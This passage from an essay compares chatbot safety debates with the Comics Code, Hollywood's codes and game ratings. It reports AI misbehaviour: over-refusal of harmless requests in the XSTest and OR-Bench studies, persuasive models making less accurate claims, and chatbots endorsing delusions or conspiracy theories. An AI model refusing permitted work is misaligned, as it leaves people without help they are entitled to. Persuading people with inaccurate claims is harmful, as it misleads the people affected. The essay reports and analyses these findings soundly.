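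The best-known trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

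In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who used the voice versions were a little less lonely than people who typed, and people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier. In a revised abstract, they report no significant effect of any assigned condition. They still found that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse results on all four measures.

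This second finding attracted the most attention, but the random assignment does not support it. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. The average participant used it for little more than five minutes a day, far less than the heavy use that worries parents.

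*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that varied how the chatbot behaved. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, altered an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through personal disclosures, simulated emotion and expressions of interest. They added or subtracted this pattern, called a steering vector, in varying amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. This let them measure the response to each dose, as in a drug trial.

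In a four-week experiment, 2,028 British adults were each assigned an AI model to use for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and the models varied in friendliness. People at first rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the friendlier models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Moderately friendly models had the largest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of friendliness.

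Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting while their enjoyment fell. They compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people go on wanting something that they like less and less. The 23% isn't a rate of addiction, because it counts anyone whose answers moved in those directions, even by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

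The friendlier models had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. Participants who discussed personal problems ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics, but this seems to be because the political conversations helped a little, not because the personal ones did harm.

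In another experiment, psychologists at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood in the short run, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and 2% in each of the other groups.

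The researchers cautioned that these results do not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. A chatbot could still do harm by replacing time with other people, but two weeks of assigned texting could not show whether it does.

Another team from the same laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that more chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and that more isolation predicted more chatbot use to about the same degree. Folk said this might point to a feedback loop, but warned that something else in people's lives could be causing both.

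In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. Each link was modest, at around 0.15 in standardised terms, so the indirect link between chatbot involvement and well-being through less time with people in person was only about −0.02.

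The order of events is uncertain because the researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, alongside well-being. Depression may lead someone to withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for earlier well-being and later chatbot use, initial chatbot use did not directly predict well-being a year later.

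This evidence is better than what legislators had about video games in 1994. The trials lasted weeks instead of minutes and measured loneliness directly, without substitutes like hot sauce. Their questions were also closer to the specific ones Orben had called for. But they give little support for the claim that chatbots harm the average user, and nearly all the participants were adults. Most proposed rules concern children, and there is good evidence about how many children use chatbots but very little about how it affects them.

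### Suicide and delusion

The most serious allegations concern people who killed themselves, or developed delusions, after long conversations with a chatbot. Some bereaved families have sued. A trial of a few thousand ordinary adults is far too small to detect such rare events, and researchers cannot ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might make them worse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not cover vulnerable users.

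Case reports can establish some things that a trial cannot. If the conversation survives, it shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, such as whether it discouraged someone from telling a parent, gave instructions, or agreed with a delusion. This is a major advantage over Wertham's cases, which readers could not check. A single authentic transcript can prove that a safeguard failed, and the developer has reason to fix that failure whether or not it caused the death.

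Individual cases cannot establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Among 100 million users of a chatbot, the world average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year would mean around 9,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of those who died would have left conversations about their distress. Wertham's evidence from his patients had the same problem, because nearly all children read comics.

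Cases of benefit are also harder to see, because a person whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or a crisis line does not appear in a coroner's file. In some earlier studies, users credited a chatbot with easing their suicidal thoughts. Those reports are also weak evidence, but anyone who counts case reports of harm should count them too.

It can also be unclear whether a person's delusions or their chatbot use came first. A person in the early stages of psychosis may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. A dated transcript can help by showing whether the person or the chatbot introduced the belief, but it cannot show whether the person would have become ill anyway. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar people with different amounts or kinds of chatbot use, preferably using the companies' own records.

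Controlled tests can measure how often chatbots go along with harmful beliefs. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), the researchers rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants, and replies got worse as conversations went on, mostly by endorsing conspiracy theories. The conversations were at most ten prompts long, and researchers typed the prompts, so the test did not measure how the replies affect the people who read them.

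The evidence of harm from chatbots resembles Fredric Wertham's early case against comics more than the later research on games, because it has no comparison group. It is better than Wertham's evidence because outsiders can check the transcripts, and because a chatbot talking to one person influences them more directly than a comic printed for millions.

### Political persuasion and election deepfakes

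In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science*, one of two large studies of AI persuasion to appear that month. They ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue increased its persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which had been a common fear, mattered much less. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

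In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

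*AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, published in October 2026, measured what people did rather than their survey answers, which are easier to change. According to Children of the Digital Age, 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments and talked to an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers then recorded whether participants signed genuine petitions and how they divided charitable donations, and found that the conversations could persuade people to act.

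Chatbots that persuade people in experiments will not necessarily swing elections, because researchers pay participants to sit through the conversation. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to start one, and its opponents could use the same tool. Persuasion is also not a harm in itself, since every canvasser attempts it. The more specific worry is that a chatbot will make false claims, or that people will consult it as a neutral source when its owner has instructed it to favour one side. The loss of accuracy that Hackenburg's team found is therefore more troubling than the size of the persuasive effect.

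Research on election deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of candidates and events) has so far found less harm than many people predicted. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive. For example, a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections that year, and found no sign that they had changed a result.

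Failing to find that a deepfake affected an election is weak evidence that it had no effect, because nobody can rerun the election without it. In Slovakia, a fake recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the 2023 election, which his party lost. Some commentators called it the first election decided by a deepfake, but no study has isolated the recording's effect, and the party may equally have lost for ordinary political reasons. Counts of viral fakes also miss material shared in private messages, and counts from 2024 are a poor guide to later elections because the tools were much worse then.

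The persuasion experiments provide stronger evidence than the laboratory studies of games, let alone the research that existed in 1994. They are many times larger, and they directly measure the outcome of interest, a person's opinion of a candidate, whereas the game studies used noise blasts as a stand-in for violence. The evidence about deepfakes in real elections is weaker because, like the comparison of game sales with crime rates, it could miss a small or slow effect.

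### Orben and Matias on faster evidence

In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who studies online platforms at Cornell University, proposed a way to get answers sooner. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they argue that technology companies release products first and leave independent scientists to look for harm with little money and limited access to data. Good causal evidence arrives late or not at all. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, and companies have little reason to pay for safety research.

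Orben and Matias recommend public registries where people can report harm from a technology, much as drivers and police report car crashes. They also propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", the amount of evidence of harm needed to start testing remedies. A panel of experts, members of the public or people affected would set the level, which would fall if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would test remedies while still studying the harm, instead of waiting for proof. Borrowing an idea from chemistry, Orben and Matias also suggest a public list that ranks products by their potential for harm, to give companies a reason to develop safer ones.

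A registry of reported chatbot harms would have the same weakness as case reports. Publicity brings in more reports, and a count can't show how common harm is unless we also know how many people used the product and for how long. Crash reports are useful partly because officials also know roughly how far people drive. Only the companies have the equivalent figures for chatbots, so a registry would work properly only if they had to share them.

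A low threshold for evidence could also encourage action based on alarm. In 1954 a panel of worried parents and psychiatrists would probably have decided that Wertham's cases were enough. But Orben and Matias want to lower the threshold for testing a remedy, not for imposing one permanently, and a test of the Comics Code might have shown that it did not reduce delinquency. This answers the objection only if legislators wait for the results. Lowering the threshold when a company is secretive is open to a separate objection, because secrecy is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that the product does harm.

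Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, prefers a narrower approach. Ambrose warns against moral panic and against treating chatbots as addictive, and wants safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. But Ambrose also accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and recommends measures for conversations about suicide and more funding for research. Ambrose differs from Orben and Matias mainly on who bears the consequences of delay. If legislators may act only on documented harm, a company can postpone the rules by withholding its data.

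The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests how a remedy could be tested. Participants with the colder models found them slightly more engaging with each session, while those with the friendlier models found them slightly less so. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less intimate and check whether users became less dependent, without waiting for proof that intimacy is harmful. The commercial obstacle is that the friendlier model had an 11-point lead in the first session. Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, which overstate how much people will like the friendlier version a month later.

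## Codes that screen content before publication

Comics publishers borrowed their method from Hollywood. In 1930 the film studios' trade association adopted the Production Code, a set of moral rules written mainly by a Jesuit priest and a Catholic publisher. Studios could disregard it at first. Then Catholic bishops organised a boycott of offending films, and from mid-1934 the industry's theatre chains showed only films with a seal of approval, according to Leab's *Production Code Administration (Hays Office)*. The studios owned most of those chains, as Today in Civil Liberties History notes. Joseph Breen, who ran the code office, had to approve each script before filming and the finished film afterwards, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Breen and the producers usually negotiated changes. By the end of the 1930s, about 98% of films in American distribution had the seal. The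 code lost much of its force in the 1950s, and ratings replaced it in 1968.

### The 1948 code and the Senate hearings

Comics publishers first tried screening before publication in July 1948, when a new trade association issued a six-point code and a seal. Only 12 of the 34 publishers joined, and they produced about a third of the comics on sale, according to the interim report on comics in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Dell, the largest publisher, had no crime or horror titles and refused to share a seal with companies that did. Its vice president testified that those companies would have used Dell "as an umbrella". William Gaines, whose company EC became known for horror, left because he would not meet the standards. By 1950 the association had stopped screening comics because it had lost too many members to afford it. The remaining members went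 on printing the seal, which appeared on some of the crime and horror comics that Senate investigators displayed in 1954.

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comics in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. Senator Estes Kefauver questioned Gaines about an EC cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe, and Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic. The exchange made the front page of The New York Times, according to the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg. Gaines wanted the industry to defend itself, but other publishers wanted a quick way to protect their business.

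In its report the following year, the subcommittee considered which businesses in the supply chain could police comics. A city newsdealer might stock 1,000 titles and had no time to read them. There were about 1,350 wholesale outlets, which the subcommittee thought too many to act as censors. Only 13 national distributors handled comics, so the subcommittee assigned them a major share of the responsibility but left primary responsibility with publishers.

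The subcommittee also drew lessons from the failure of the 1948 code. A code had to be explicit, the public had to know about it and look for the seal, and an independent office with enough trained staff had to enforce it. Nearly all publishers also had to take part, because parents could learn nothing from a missing seal if many respectable comics had none.

The subcommittee preferred self-regulation to a new law, but warned that if the publishers' latest effort failed, "other ways and means must- and will- be found" to protect children. It asked for more research, but wanted standards that would eliminate anything potentially harmful in the meantime, without waiting for proof of harm. Since almost any story might upset or mislead some child, this principle sets no clear limit on what a code should ban.

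### How the 1954 code worked

According to *'Operation Clean-Up' and After*, a chapter on the campaign against comics, Gaines called the first meeting of publishers, hoping to set up an association that would study whether comics caused delinquency. The publishers instead voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended his best-selling series, and he walked out. Seventeen publishers announced the Comics Magazine Association of America on 7 September 1954, and 28 of the industry's 31 publishers had joined by December. The association claimed to represent 90% of the industry's output, but that cannot be right, because Dell stayed out and its 435 million sales in 1953 were about 40% of even the highest estimate of the total.

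The association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to administer its code. Murphy said that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone connected with a case to blame comics for a youngster's misdeeds. He still agreed to take the job only if horror comics were cancelled, and publishers dropped 35 titles before the code took effect.

The code of 26 October 1954 had 41 provisions, 32 on stories and artwork and nine on advertisements. The full text, in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, forbade sympathy for criminals, disrespect for police and judges, and any scene with vampires, werewolves or ghouls. Good had to triumph "in every instance". Other provisions had little to do with crime or horror, such as a ban on treating divorce humorously and a requirement to use good grammar wherever possible. An unnumbered clause banned anything else that violated the code's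 "spirit and intent" and that the office considered in bad taste.

In *Censorship of Comic Books* (1955), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the code. It did not object to a publisher setting its own standards, but it argued that when most of an industry adopts the same standards, writers and publishers avoid unusual ideas for fear of public attack and financial loss. It also thought the seal put pressure on local distributors, whom campaign groups were already watching.

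Publishers had to send Murphy's office the original artwork before printing. Murphy and five reviewers checked it against the code and asked for changes. After approving each page, they kept a microfilm copy and allowed the publisher to put the seal on the cover. Several months later they compared the microfilm with the printed comic, which let them catch any publisher who had ignored their changes.

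By late December 1954 the office had reviewed 400 issues of 285 titles, rejected 126 stories and had publishers replace 5,656 panels, or about 14 per issue. A typical comic contained three to five stories, so the office rejected roughly 6% to 10% of the stories it reviewed. Murphy's staff therefore required changes more often than they blocked publication. Most often, they had artists redraw women to give them what Murphy called "the Dior look".

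The code had no legal force, but most publishers needed wholesalers to get their comics to newsstands. The association's president, John Goldwater, had predicted that distributors would not block comics without the seal, because doing so might be illegal. But Nyberg found that wholesalers handled only approved comics, except for Dell's and *Classics Illustrated*. The Senate subcommittee had thought it impractical to use so many separate firms as censors, but with the seal, wholesalers could check the cover instead of judging each comic themselves.

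Gaines held out for a few months, then joined at the end of 1954. He said he had to choose between closing his offices and joining "this censorship body". Joining did not save his comics, because wholesalers were still reluctant to handle them even with the seal.

### Effects on content, state laws and sales

The code changed what publishers printed. In *Tales from the Code* (2012), the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which defends comics creators and sellers, compares two versions of one comic. In the approved version, a woman's cleavage and some violent drawings are gone, but the accompanying text is unchanged, so part of the story no longer makes sense.

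A committee of parents and other volunteers in Cincinnati had been rating comics since 1948, and its ratings give a rough measure of the change. It found nothing objectionable in 41% of comics in 1954, 37% in 1955 and 57% in 1956. In 1956 it still objected to something in 105 of the 203 comics with the seal (52%), but only 10 of the 65 without it (15%). The companies that could sell comics without the seal mostly published mild stories for young children, so this difference does not mean that the code made comics worse. The committee was also strict. It had rated an issue of the boxing comic *Joe Palooka* objectionable because of four panels, while calling the series very good.

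Fredric Wertham dismissed the code as a publicity stunt. At a New York legislative hearing in February 1955, he brandished a bullwhip and a throwing knife he had ordered through an advertisement in an approved comic, even though the code banned advertisements for knives. Murphy called the lapse an oversight and cancelled the advertisements, which had appeared in 47 comics.

The legislators had promised to cooperate with the industry, but after the hearing they proposed four bills. The governor signed two of them in May, including one that made it a crime to publish comics devoted mainly to crime, illicit sex or horror. By July 1955, according to *'Operation Clean-Up' and After*, thirteen states had banned such comics or restricted their sale to adults, though the chapter's list names only twelve. The publishers had adopted the code largely to prevent legislation, but in those states it came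 too late or failed to persuade lawmakers.

Sales also fell steeply, but the code was only one cause. The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* estimated that monthly sales dropped from 90 million copies in 1953 to 50 million in July 1955 and 40 million at the end of that year. The number of titles fell from 364 in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956. But the first approved comics came out around March 1955, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that bad publicity was already reducing sales when publishers adopted the code. Nyberg adds that publishers had trouble with distribution and were losing readers to television. The figures are too few and too rough to separate these causes. The Senate subcommittee, for example, put monthly circulation in 1953 at 68 million, not 90 million.

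The Comics Code's effect is clearer for particular companies. It ended most horror comics, and Nyberg attributes the closure of several publishers partly to its restrictions.

### "Judgment Day" and the Spider-Man drug story

In 1955 EC Comics wanted to reprint "Judgment Day", a science-fiction story against racial prejudice. An astronaut visits a planet where orange robots discriminate against blue ones, and decides the robots are not ready to join Earth's republic. The last panel shows that the astronaut is black.

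Murphy's office objected, but accounts differ. Gaines recalled that the office rejected the story, which showed sweat on a black man's face, under the rule against ridiculing a race, and gave way when he threatened to sue. In a second account, Gaines never obtained approval and printed the seal anyway. His business manager said Murphy objected to the robots because Murphy believed on religious grounds that only humans could think. Nyberg does not choose between these accounts, and neither Gaines nor his manager was a neutral witness. If Gaines was right, the office used a rule against racism to reject an anti-racist story. Gaines resigned from the association on 25 October 1955 and concentrated on *Mad*, which the code did not cover because it was a magazine.

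Reviewers could also apply the code too literally. The code banned werewolves, so in 1970 the office objected to a DC story whose narrator mentioned "a wandering wolfman". The phrase referred to the story's writer, Marv Wolfman. The office relented on condition that DC credit him by name.

The best-known dispute began when a federal health department asked Stan Lee, the editor of Marvel Comics, for a story about the dangers of drugs. The code did not mention drugs, but the office that enforced it refused to approve a Spider-Man story that showed someone using them. Marvel published the story without the seal in three issues dated May to July 1971.

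Nyberg's account of this episode, drawn from the association's files, is less dramatic than the story of defiance Lee often told. Marvel first asked for permission. The association refused, then began to review the code. In December 1970 publishers agreed on revisions that would take effect on 1 February 1971. On that day they held a special meeting to reprimand Marvel. Its representative promised that after the Spider-Man issues Marvel would publish nothing without the seal. The association then added rules that allowed stories about drugs. The revised code also permitted horror comics again, although publishers still could not use the words "horror" or "terror" in titles.

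The dispute showed that the publishers could correct a bad rule, but only after 16 years and pressure from one of the largest among them. They still assumed that every comic had to suit children. The code offered only approval or rejection, whereas a film-style system with several age categories would have allowed stories for adults.

### The end of the Comics Code

The code lost its power when comics reached readers by another route. From the 1970s, specialist distributors supplied comic shops directly, bypassing the wholesalers who handled magazines. Shops in this "direct market" were willing to sell comics without the seal, so new publishers could ignore the code, and established ones created separate lines for the shops. As ordinary retailers stopped stocking comics, the wholesalers' refusal to carry comics without the seal mattered less.

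In the 1980s DC threatened to drop the seal, calling the 1971 code an embarrassment. The association responded in 1989 by publishing broad principles and keeping its detailed guidelines secret. This satisfied DC but departed from the Senate subcommittee's advice that the public should understand what the seal meant.

Marvel left the Comics Code in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. By then publishers had already made the Code's seal much less prominent, and Gravett's *Seal of Approval* shows how much it shrank on *Superman* covers between 1955 and 2011. Most newer publishers never joined, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wizard Magazine Ends, Wizard World Goes Public*. Advertisers had also largely stopped basing decisions on the seal. The comics writer Peter David argued in *Code in My Nose* (2010) that a group offended by a comic would picket the publisher and pressure its advertisers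 whether or not the cover had a seal. If he was right, the seal publishers were paying for no longer protected them from such campaigns.

DC announced in January 2011 that it was leaving the Comics Code, and Archie Comics, the last remaining member, followed a day later. The Comics Journal's *John Goldwater, the Comics Code Authority, and Archie* reports that Archie had not submitted comics for review for a year or more. Bleeding Cool (2011) reported that the association's management firm had stopped working for it in 2009. DC said that it had submitted comics until December 2010, but would not say to whom. As in the early 1950s, the seal remained in use after at least some of the review behind it had stopped.

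### AI companies' content policies

AI developers also write rules and try to stop prohibited content before anyone sees it, but each company does this for its own products. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, people who break the rules may lose access. The company's Model Spec describes how its models should respond to different requests.

Developers apply such rules during training by rewarding the model for declining certain requests, so that it will most likely refuse them. Separate programs called classifiers can also check a request or a finished output and block it, and the company can then warn or suspend the user. Murphy's staff read every page and could discuss it with the publisher, whereas an AI system has to judge a new request in seconds and the user has nobody to negotiate with.

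OpenAI uses several of these methods against child sexual abuse material. It announced new measures on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT now warns users who ask for such material, directs them to specialist help and suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently. OpenAI also began offering some other companies a free classifier that scores images to guide human reviewers.

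In early tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Reviewers would find as many real cases among 52 flagged images as they previously found among 100, so each flag was nearly twice as likely to be correct and staff would examine fewer innocent pictures. These figures do not show how many abusive images the classifier missed.

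Rules against child sexual abuse material have almost universal support, but OpenAI has found it much harder to settle its rules on sexual content for adults. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of a move away from what it called "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

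OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that staff, advisers and investors had objected. OpenAI confirmed the hold as it refocused on other products, according to TechSpot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

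OpenAI reversed its policy within six months, without any law requiring it to, while the Comics Code had no major revision for more than 16 years. A single company can correct a mistake faster than an association of competitors can, but its users can be less sure that today's rule will apply next month. One company's rule also doesn't bind the others, whereas in 1955 a publisher who rejected the common standard risked losing access to most newsstands. Adults who wanted such content could already use xAI's chatbot Grok, which had a "Spicy" mode with looser limits.

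OpenAI also announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give people it classifies as teenagers less information about weapons and security systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). These limits apply even when a question "appears harmless", according to Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). Restrictions on reconstructing past mass attacks apply to users of all ages. OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

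Separate rules for teenagers avoid the Comics Code's main defect, holding all comics to a standard for children. But they depend on identifying teenagers correctly, and an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets the stricter version. Because the rule deliberately covers questions that seem harmless, it will also block some that really are harmless. A student writing about the history of hunting rifles may get less help so that the system is less likely to assist someone planning a shooting. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each case occurs. The promised report could help show this if it includes mistaken refusals.

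### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

AI systems can make the same kind of mistake as the reviewers who objected to Marv Wolfman's name. A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which means stopping a program, because the question resembles one about violence. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it by counting how many harmless but dangerous-looking requests a model declines.

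In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe requests. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests outright. The following year, Justin Cui and colleagues tested many models on a much larger set called OR-Bench and found that models that refused more of the dangerous requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. A developer can therefore make its model look safer by making it more cautious about everything, unless someone tests both kinds of request.

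Developers have since reduced the problem. Anthropic reported that its 2025 models refused well under 1% of the harmless requests in its own tests. That figure isn't comparable with the 38% for Llama 2, because Röttger's team chose wording likely to trigger mistaken refusals. A low average can also hide a high rate on particular subjects. Someone seeking sexual health advice or writing a crime novel may get far more refusals than someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

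Even so, this is better evidence than anyone had about the Comics Code. Murphy's count of 126 rejected stories does not show how many rejections were mistaken. Outside researchers can send a chatbot the same request a hundred times to see whether its decisions are consistent, which nobody could do with a story submitted to the Code's office.

Such tests still don't detect when people stop attempting things they expect a censor to reject, a harm the ACLU worried about in 1955. For example, the results don't include a novelist who gives up on a chatbot after two refusals.

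### App stores and payment networks

No AI company needs a shared seal to reach the public, but many depend on app stores and payment networks. Like the comics wholesalers, these stores and networks can cut a product off from customers or income by refusing to handle it.

Apple and Google review apps before admitting them to their stores, and Apple's rules ban overtly sexual material. But they review the app, not the millions of things it may later generate. They can't reject a single output the way a wholesaler could return one comic and keep the rest of the publisher's line. They can only demand changes to the app or, as their strongest penalty, remove it. In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people on X, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores. Removing X would have affected everyone who used it on a phone, most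 of whom had never asked Grok for such an image. People can also open most chatbots in a web browser without an app store.

Payment companies have broader reach because they handle money for websites as well as apps. They also have legal reasons to care about content. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reported that in July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face allegations that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub. The judge dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company. The ruling does not establish that the allegations against Visa are true, and the case is not about AI. But it gives card networks a reason to avoid websites where users can generate sexual images, since a similar lawsuit could cost a network far more than it earns from one customer.

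That imbalance encourages payment companies to reject lawful material too. In July 2025, after pressure over sexual content in games, the online shop Itch.io hid all its adult titles, many of them lawful, from search while it checked whether they met payment companies' requirements. The ACLU's distinction between one publisher's standards and an industry's common code applies to AI companies as well. They write separate policies, but if most of them rely on the same few card networks, those networks' rules can become a common code that no AI company wrote. Unlike the comics publishers, AI companies and their users cannot vote to change it.

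### Open-weight models

The Comics Code depended on wholesalers, because publishers could not easily reach readers without them. An open-weight model removes a similar dependence on its developer, since people can download it and run it themselves. The developer does not see their requests and cannot suspend them or recall their copies. The person running the model decides which safeguards to keep. Kirk and colleagues altered such a model for research, making it more or less friendly, but others can use the same freedom to produce images that a commercial service would refuse to make.

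Generating images at home bypasses screening more completely than the direct market in comics did. A comic shop that ignored the seal still decided what to stock, and customers or the police could complain to it. Someone generating images at home needs no shop, and outsiders may learn of the images only if that person shares them, by which time the victim of a fake nude may already have been harmed.

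Some gatekeepers remain because people have to find the models somewhere. Civitai, a website for sharing image models and pictures made with them, lost its card-payment processor in May 2025 over its explicit content. The same month, it banned models and images that depicted real people. Payment companies can thus make it harder for an ordinary user to find a model designed for abuse, but they cannot remove copies already on people's computers.

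Developers can also act before release, by leaving abusive images out of the training data or by not publishing the model's parameters. Publishing them lets outside researchers examine the model and lets small companies use it without depending on a large one. But a developer that publishes them has to do most of its screening beforehand, when it knows least about what people will ask for.

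## Age ratings

The Production Code and the Comics Code offered only approval or refusal, so every approved work had to suit children. With age ratings, a work can be released with a label giving the youngest age for which a board considers it suitable. Cinemas and shops then turn younger customers away. Adults can see a violent film uncut, but the rating protects children only if someone enforces it.

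### Hollywood's change in 1968

By the mid-1960s the studios were no longer willing to follow their own code. In 1966 the code office made an exception for *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, whose dialogue broke the rules, and Warner Bros. required cinemas to admit under-18s only with a parent. Later that year MGM released *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary after the office denied it a seal. In April 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that states could stop minors from buying sexual material that was legal for adults, which made local film classification more likely.

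Jack Valenti, who ran the film studios' trade association, replaced the Production Code with four ratings on 1 November 1968. G films were for everyone. M films were for "mature audiences", though anyone could buy a ticket. Under-16s needed a parent or guardian to see an R film and could not see an X film at all. The association later renamed M as PG, raised the age limit for R and X to 17, added PG-13 in 1984 and replaced X with NC-17 in 1990.

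A board of parents watches each finished film and votes on its rating. A producer who dislikes the result can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. Film-makers may also release a film unrated, but many cinemas will not show unrated or NC-17 films, so studios often require directors to deliver a film rated R or lower. Ratings reduced the pressure to cut films made for adults but did not remove it.

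### A rating board for games

By the time of the Senate hearing on video games in December 1993, the two main console makers, Nintendo and Sega, had taken different approaches to violent content. Nintendo screened games for its console and had the blood in *Mortal Kombat* replaced with grey sweat. Sega allowed the blood and put its own age rating on the box. Sega's version sold much better, and Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel the following year. At the hearing, executives from the two companies attacked each other instead of defending the industry together.

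Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, who led the hearings, wanted one rating system for all games. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that would step in if the industry failed to produce such a system. Publishers formed a trade association in April and presented the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to Congress in July. The board was rating games by September. Like the comics publishers, the games publishers acted to avoid legislation, but they could usually comply by printing a rating on the box, without changing the game.

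### How the ESRB rates a packaged game

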